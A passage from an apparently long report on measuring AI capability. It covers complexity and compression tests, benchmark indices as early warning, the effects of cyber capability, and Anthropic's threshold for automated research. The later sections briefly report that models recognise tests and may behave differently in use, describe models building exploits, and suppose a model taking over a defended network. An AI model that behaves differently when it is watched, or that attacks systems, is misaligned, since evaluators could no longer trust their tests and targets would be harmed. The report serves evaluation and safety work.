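Hernández-Orallo describes the bits as a ratio scale, on which each extra bit doubles the work of an ideal search for the answer. But the number of bits depends on the model used as the reference machine. By the same calculation, GPT-5.6 Sol's ability is about 160 bits with Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 152 with Microsoft's Phi-4 and 239 with the smaller Qwen3-8B, partly because each reference machine certified a different set of items. To compare models from different years, an evaluator would have to preserve one reference machine and use it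 every time. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote and checked the items, marked the replies and also took the test, so the items may suit it better than they suit other models.

### Writing programs for real data

In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use real-world data as well as artificial strings. They give a model a sequence of bytes, shown as numbers from 0 to 255, and ask for the shortest Python program that prints it. One example is a sequence of 74 bytes, or 592 bits, that begins irregularly, counts up in threes, then in ones and then in fives, and ends by repeating an earlier stretch. The standard compression program gzip can't shorten it. A program in a small language designed for such sequences takes 320 bits, more than half of which store the irregular beginning.

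The real data consist of Wikipedia text, human DNA and recorded speech, cut into sequences of 128 bytes. The table gives the share of programs that printed the right sequence. The number in brackets is the average length of the correct programs relative to the gzip-compressed data, so a value below 1 means the programs were shorter on average.

| Model | Text | DNA | Speech (8-bit) | Artificial sequences |
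|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5% (3.17) | 24.8% (2.06) | 15.0% (1.66) | 33.3% (2.18) |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% (1.94) | 50.3% (1.73) | 36.4% (1.43) | 44.7% (1.65) |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 92.5% (0.56) |

Llama and GPT-4o date from 2024, so these figures don't measure current models. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did about as well as GPT-4o. Yoran and colleagues read a sample of the correct programs from Llama and GPT-4o. Over 95% of those for real data just repeated the input, sometimes in several pieces, compared with only 20% of those for artificial sequences, which always have a rule. Copying is therefore common on this test too, but the score handles it better than φ does. A copy counts as correct but scores poorly for length, so nobody has to decide how many points it deserves.

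Yoran and colleagues argue that the test can't saturate, because nobody can prove that a program is the shortest. For the same reason, if scores stop improving, nobody can tell whether it's because no shorter programs exist. If a stretch of speech is mostly noise, a program that copies the data verbatim may be close to the best possible answer, and a perfect model would score no better than a mediocre one. Comparison with gzip sets a minimum standard but doesn't show how much shorter a program could be.

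### Language models as compressors

Any model that predicts text can also compress it. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, encodes a symbol in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. In the 74-byte example, a language model gave the first number a probability of 0.00028, so encoding it took 11.8 bits. The last number, which completes the repeated stretch, had a probability of 0.97 and took 0.04 bits. The whole sequence took 416 bits, more than the 320-bit program but less than gzip's output.

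Researchers proposed compression as a test of AI long before the current models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea to a 1999 proposal by Matthew Mahoney and to the Hutter Prize of 2006, which rewards better compression of Wikipedia. In 2023, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues showed that large models can serve as general-purpose compressors, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). However, the recipient needs the same model to decompress the data, and Yoran and colleagues point out that this means gigabytes of model weights. Their test avoids this requirement because a program can run without the model that wrote it.

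*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes the 2023 construction as heuristic and aims to formalize the connection. Its main result is that good next-token predictors are equivalent to good compression schemes of a kind called monotone. This supports using compression to measure how well a model predicts text, but the theorem doesn't establish whether good prediction amounts to general capability.

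*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) measured how many bits per character various language models need to encode text from outside sources. The paper defined intelligence as a model's average score on benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. This average rose almost linearly as the number of bits fell. The result therefore shows that compression correlates with benchmark scores. We would expect this from the general factor, because if some models are better than others at nearly everything, they will probably also be better at predicting text.

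Compression is still a useful extra measurement that takes little effort, because it needs only fresh text and no questions or answer key. It is less suitable for following the strongest models. Calculating the bits requires the probability a model gives each token, which companies often keep private. A model that has memorised the text will compress it too well. Predicting the next character also gives a reasoning model no chance to work through a problem, so gains from longer reasoning may hardly show.

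Later work has questioned how far the linear relation extends. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) argues that the relation needs separate testing on code, because earlier studies treated code as ordinary language despite its strict rules and explicit structures. *Information Capacity* (2025) divides the benefit of a model's compression by the computing power it uses. Small and large models from one series get similar values, so the measure is useful for comparing the efficiency of different series but can't show that the large model in a series is more capable than the small one.

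### Weighting tests by complexity and similarity

Complexity can also determine how much each test counts in a collection. Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, propose this as a remedy for benchmarks that average many tasks without accounting for how hard or how similar they are. (Legg and Veness's measure for simple agents is also abbreviated AIQ.) They represent each test as a point whose distance from the origin is the test's complexity, and place similar tests close together. The points enclose a volume that shrinks when an agent performs badly on the tests, and the remaining volume is the agent's AIQ.

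They define the complexity of a test μ through the smallest agent that can do it:

C(μ) = ∫ MDL(π) dV, for performance V from 0 to 1

Here π is the smallest agent that reaches performance V, and MDL is the length of its shortest description. If a 100-bit agent can reach any performance up to 0.5, and any higher performance takes a 500-bit agent, the complexity is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 500 = 300 bits. Nobody can compute these shortest descriptions either, so Pereyda and Holder use practical substitutes, including one based on entropy.

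Pereyda and Holder's approach would help with a weakness of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which counts a benchmark twice if its makers publish it in two halves. In their space, the two halves would lie at almost the same point, so splitting the benchmark would add almost no volume. But volume also falls steeply as scores drop. With three completely dissimilar tests, one along each axis, an agent that scores 50% on all of them keeps only an eighth of the volume, and an agent with two perfect scores and a zero keeps none. A single weak area therefore lowers the result severely, as it does with a geometric mean.

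Pereyda and Holder describe their test suite as a proof of concept. They used simple domains whose complexity and similarity they already knew, and left large modern systems to future work. It is unknown how well the substitutes for complexity would work on something like a software engineering benchmark.

### What the scores predict

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues note that models can improve on ordinary benchmarks while getting worse on SuperARC, and see this as evidence that their test captures a more fundamental part of intelligence. A faulty test would also diverge from the benchmarks, so SuperARC needs to be checked against some other achievement that it ought to predict. They associate the test with scientific creativity, so one could check whether models with a higher φ are better at recovering an unfamiliar physical law from data. The current scores would be of little use for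 this comparison because 15 of the 28 models are tied at zero.

C-test ONE reports an initial correlation of 0.76 between ability on its test and on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on the ten models that appear in both. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.94. Part of the correlation also comes from including both small, weak models and the best current ones, which almost any test would separate. The evidence would be stronger if the test could rank models with similar index scores and those rankings predicted which models do better at work that neither measure includes.

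These tests can supply new items without needing human norms, and C-test ONE can also estimate the items' difficulty in advance. But a developer with access to the generator can produce training examples just as easily. Yoran and colleagues trained SeqCoder on a million artificial sequences and the programs that made them. It solved 92.5% of new artificial sequences, more than twice GPT-4o's share, but almost none of the real ones. Someone who saw only the artificial-sequence result would have concluded that SeqCoder, with eight billion parameters, was far better than GPT-4o at finding patterns. Evaluators could guard against this by keeping the generator private, or by adding a second one with different rules and checking whether the model scores as well on its items.

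## General measures as early warning

To give useful early warning, a measure of AI capability would need to change before the harm occurs, have a threshold set in advance, raise few false alarms and be tied to an action. A flood gauge upstream of a town, for example, is useful because the water reaches it hours before it reaches the houses, the council has already decided which level is dangerous, ordinary rain rarely raises the river that high, and residents know where to go when it does.

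The first property is the hardest to get. Public indices can include only models that outsiders have tested or whose developers have published scores, and by then a developer may have been using the model internally for months. Setting a threshold beforehand also makes it harder to dismiss a worrying score once it is known.

### How long a doubling would take to show

Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year and the pace suddenly doubles to 30. The gap between the index and its old trend line then grows by 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month. If an evaluator has decided to act when the gap reaches three points, that takes 3 / 1.25 = 2.4 months. The evaluator also has to wait for a new model before the gap shows up in the data. In Epoch AI's published table for its index, the ECI, new records came about six weeks apart between August 2025 and June 2026, which adds a little over three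 weeks on average. The evaluator would therefore act after about three months.

This example assumes that we know the old trend exactly, that the pace doubles overnight and that scores contain no error. The last assumption is the most generous. The best models' ECI scores have 90% intervals of about three points either side, so a model exactly on the trend would score three or more points above it about one time in 20. With eight record-setting models a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about a third. And when the true deviation is exactly three points, the measured one falls short half the time. To have a 95% chance of an alarm from a single model, the true deviation has to reach about six points:

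| Change of pace | Extra points per month | Months to a 3-point deviation | Months to a 6-point deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% faster | 0.375 | 8 | 16 |
| Twice as fast | 1.25 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Three times as fast | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

In the 4.8 months it takes to detect a doubling reliably, models would gain 12 points. Requiring two models in a row above the line would reduce false alarms but delay detection further.

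Actual breaks have taken longer to detect. The best-fitting date for the ECI's 2024 break is April, but the analysis that found it used scores up to December 2025. In November 2026, METR reported faster progress at Anthropic that had begun around October 2025. An analyst can date a break only after enough later models have come out, which is often too late for a warning.

### A jump in cyber capability

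In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded a sudden advance in one dangerous domain. It tracks models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Then came Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

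AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, partly because the models had reached the limit of its tests. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI had capped how much text the model could process to make its results comparable with those of older models. Without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

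The ECI stayed close to its trend. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, and a straight line through the record-setting models since then gives about 160 for late April 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and its more expensive Pro version 161.7. Someone who watched only the ECI would have seen nothing unusual about GPT-5.5, although results on AISI's cyber tests had already risen above their trend.

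Mythos Preview is a less convincing example of a general index missing a jump. It has no score on the general ECI, so that index could not have shown one. Anthropic's own version, the AECI, did. The best AECI score had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, or roughly five months of progress at the earlier rate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed the model seven months ahead of its cyber trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Five months is well inside that interval, so the jump in cyber capability may have been no larger than the jump in general capability.

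Two later models are better evidence that a general score can conceal differences between domains. In July 2026, Anthropic reported an AECI of 162.1 for Claude Opus 5 and 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5, a difference far smaller than the error in either score. It also tested both on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build attacks on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos 5 produced 132 complete attacks and Opus 5 produced 99. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity. The Mythos line was still ahead in September, when Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests.

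The older Claude Opus 4.8 produced only two complete attacks on ExploitBench, although its public ECI is just four points below that of Opus 5. A count of complete attacks therefore gives little early warning, because it stays near zero until a model can manage every step. ExploitBench also awards partial credit for up to 16 stages of an attack. When the test software urged models to keep going, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.6 stages and Opus 5 averaged 10.1. An evaluator tracking stages would have seen Opus 4.8 complete about a third of them on average, even though it finished very few attacks.

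Events outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected companies so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations exceeded its 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited networking software that other AI tools had already scanned. Vulnerability counts depend on effort as well as capability, and they rise only once people are using the model.

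### ARC-AGI-3 as an alarm

ARC-AGI-3, the third generation of Chollet's puzzles, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the goal as well as the rules. When it came out in March 2026, Semafor reported that ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, said the test would provide a warning when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. According to Semafor, Chollet himself was more cautious, saying that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI.

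The best score in ARC Prize's verified results then rose from 0.50% for the March release to 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Progress sped up from about 7 to about 24 percentage points a month, but in log-odds it held almost steady at a little over one unit a month, so whether it accelerated again depends on the units. The rise was very fast on either scale, so the choice of units matters less here than it does for a slight bend in a trend.

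The harness matters much more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on a second harness on the same day. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The second, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had drawn attention to these features five weeks earlier, using results from GPT-5.6 Sol.

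With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than on the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

An alarm set at 90% would therefore have been triggered on only one of the two harnesses, so whoever sets the threshold also has to choose the harness. The standard harness is better for measuring the pace of progress, but the higher score may be more relevant for a warning because it is closer to what people can do with the product.

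ARC Prize concluded that Astra was a "noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" but did not claim that it was AGI. It pointed out that it had said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Astra had nevertheless surprised the test's designers. They had expected that even models able to win the games would need many more moves than people, but with the Provider Adapter Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. (The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it.)

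The same model's result on the ECI is less alarming. Astra's score of 167 is about two points above the straight line through earlier records, well within the usual error. Results from a set of novel games and an average over many benchmarks can reasonably differ on whether one model is a jump, but a government that relied on both would need to decide beforehand which to believe.

ARC Prize responded to the result by publishing scores for both harnesses and looking into tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. In its launch announcement, OpenAI quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who called Astra a meaningful step change. The company also said it was releasing the model to a limited set of organisations that day and to paying ChatGPT users over the coming days. No public evidence has emerged that a developer or government delayed or restricted a model because of its ARC-AGI-3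 score, and nobody seems to have promised to do so.

### How Anthropic uses its index

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research, based partly on the pace of progress. Anthropic says the threshold would be reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically, probably as a result of automating research. To judge whether such an acceleration has happened, the company looks for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

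Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, introduced the AECI as a way to look for such a doubling. Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores of its record-setting models, one before a break date and one after, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three break dates and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

The range is so wide because the later line depends mostly on the newest model, Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above the old trend of 13.6 points a year. If the break came with Claude Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, the models gained about 8.1 points when the old trend predicted 2.3, a ratio of roughly 3.6. If it came with Claude Opus 4.5, four and a half months before Mythos Preview, they gained 10.9 points instead of 5.1, a ratio of about 2.1. The same deviation gives a much larger ratio over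 a shorter period. The AECI is also least certain for the strongest models, because most of the benchmarks behind it are too easy for them.

On most reasonable choices, then, the pace had at least doubled. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because the model did not seem close, in everyday use, to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. It also judged that AI had not caused the pace to double. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic calls these interviews its most direct evidence and also the evidence it can least substantiate in public.

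It also argued that individual productivity is not the same as the pace of research. Staff who answered a survey estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, and Anthropic estimated that productivity would have to rise roughly ten times further to double overall progress. The company also looked into several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution, and found that the contributions were smaller than first claimed.

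Anthropic's remaining argument is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, and any AI help with that work came from earlier models. The index can't show how much Mythos Preview speeds up research until its successors exist, so even a perfect measurement of the slope would lag the risk by one model generation.

In this case a real alarm was followed by an investigation, which didn't happen with ARC-AGI-3. But the company that carried out the investigation would also have faced the consequences of a positive finding. Outside review helps somewhat. For its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR received non-public material that included some results of the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. This makes it more important to establish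 what caused the speed-up, because its size alone doesn't determine whether the company has crossed its own threshold.

By July 2026, another of Anthropic's early-warning tests had stopped being useful. Anthropic used to give models a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up research much. Opus 5 exceeded the human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so passing is no longer much evidence of what a model can do. Anthropic again gave most weight to everyday use, in which Opus 5 did not seem close to replacing its researchers either. That assessment may well be right, but it relies on judgment rather than a fixed threshold. When Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview in April, one already considered it a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of becoming one with three months' work on the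 software around it.

### Thresholds for separate domains

Apart from automated research, Anthropic's policy concentrates on specific dangers. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risks of a misaligned model in high-stakes settings. One reason for separating the risks is that a general score doesn't show which harm to prepare for. A model that can help with a pathogen and one that can break into a bank's network might have the same ECI but need different expert testers and safeguards.

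Opus 5 shows how a domain result can lead to a specific action. Its cyber tests placed it above Opus 4.8 and in some cases close to Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore gave it safeguards like those on Claude Fable 5, the Mythos-class model that it sells to the public. One system screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity, and another model checks whatever it flags. Anthropic made an exception for finding flaws in source code, so that programmers could use Opus 5 to secure their own work. Anthropic could not have decided which cyber activities to block and which to allow from an AECI of 162 alone.

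### Whether a general factor would give any warning

Some sceptics think that tracking general capability is worse than useless, because it encourages people to wait for a signal that will never come. They argued in 2023 that many people who would never claim that AI has an IQ still reason as if it did. Those people expect AI to advance through recognisable levels, such as dog and junior programmer, and to cause a few small disasters before any large one, which would give everyone time to stop.

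The sceptics reply that AI abilities have always arrived in an unexpected order. People once regarded chess and logic as the highest forms of thought, then art and language, and machines mastered them while still failing at things any child can do. Researchers who moved from GPT-2 to GPT-3 kept discovering abilities they had not predicted. The sceptics argue that if a general factor worked for AI as it does for people, researchers could have predicted these abilities from a few tests. They add that people get used to each advance, so events that would have alarmed them five years earlier pass without reaction.

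Part of the sceptics' argument was that AI has no general factor, but benchmark studies have since found a strong one. Critics objected at the time that a general factor requires only that gains on one task tend to go with gains on others, and that GPT-4 had improved at many things together. Some of these critics conceded, however, that a positive manifold among existing models doesn't reveal the order in which new abilities will appear, and a warning depends on that order.

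Another critic argued that a strong general factor is instead a reason to expect fewer warnings. If dangerous abilities are strongly correlated, they should arrive close together, leaving less time between a small disaster and a large one.

Whether that follows depends on how far apart in difficulty the abilities are. Suppose models typically learn to find flaws in software at an ECI of 160 and to take over a defended network unaided at 165. At a pace of 14 points a year, the first ability gives about four months' warning of the second, or about two if the pace doubles. If the level at which each ability arrives varies independently around these values with a standard deviation of one point, the order almost never reverses. If the standard deviation is five points, the more dangerous ability comes first about one time in four. A strong general factor therefore makes the order more reliable,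 but it can't lengthen the warning, which depends on the gap in difficulty and the pace.

As a practical alternative, the critics proposed building good tests of particular tasks, such as persuasion, bioweapons and getting round safety measures, and using them to track progress. Developers and AISI have since done much of this. The tests are expensive and quickly become too easy, as AISI's six long tasks did.

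Complexity-based tests might give earlier signals because harder items are easy to generate, but no published study seems to have checked whether their scores have ever risen before other measures did. SuperARC can't be used to check this while more than half of the models tested on it are tied at zero, and C-test ONE is too new to have a record. Researchers could check fairly simply by freezing one test, running it on each record-setting model as it comes out, and seeing whether its scores jump before scores on tests like AISI's do.

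### A trigger for closer testing

A more modest use of general measures is to decide when to run the expensive tests. A false alarm then leads to some unnecessary testing rather than a halted product, so evaluators can set the threshold low. The dispute over units also matters less, because the score only has to rise when models improve.

The 2026 record suggests basing such a rule on the level of capability rather than the trend. A rule requiring full cyber and biological tests for any model at least three points above the trend line would not have applied to GPT-5.5 Pro, which was about 1.6 points above it. The model would have been tested if the threshold had been three points above the previous record, since it beat GPT-5.4 Pro by 3.2. Steady growth of 14 points a year is enough to bring new dangers within reach, but it would not trigger a rule based only on acceleration. At that pace,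 the rule based on the previous record would require a full round of tests roughly every three months.

Evaluators need to check new versions of existing models as well as new releases. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a network called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Closer testing can also miss dangerous behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use, and Anthropic reports elevated levels of this kind of test awareness in Opus 5. Neither rule would catch a model trained mainly for cyberattacks, which could be dangerous despite an unremarkable general score, so evaluators would have to test such models whatever their place on the index.
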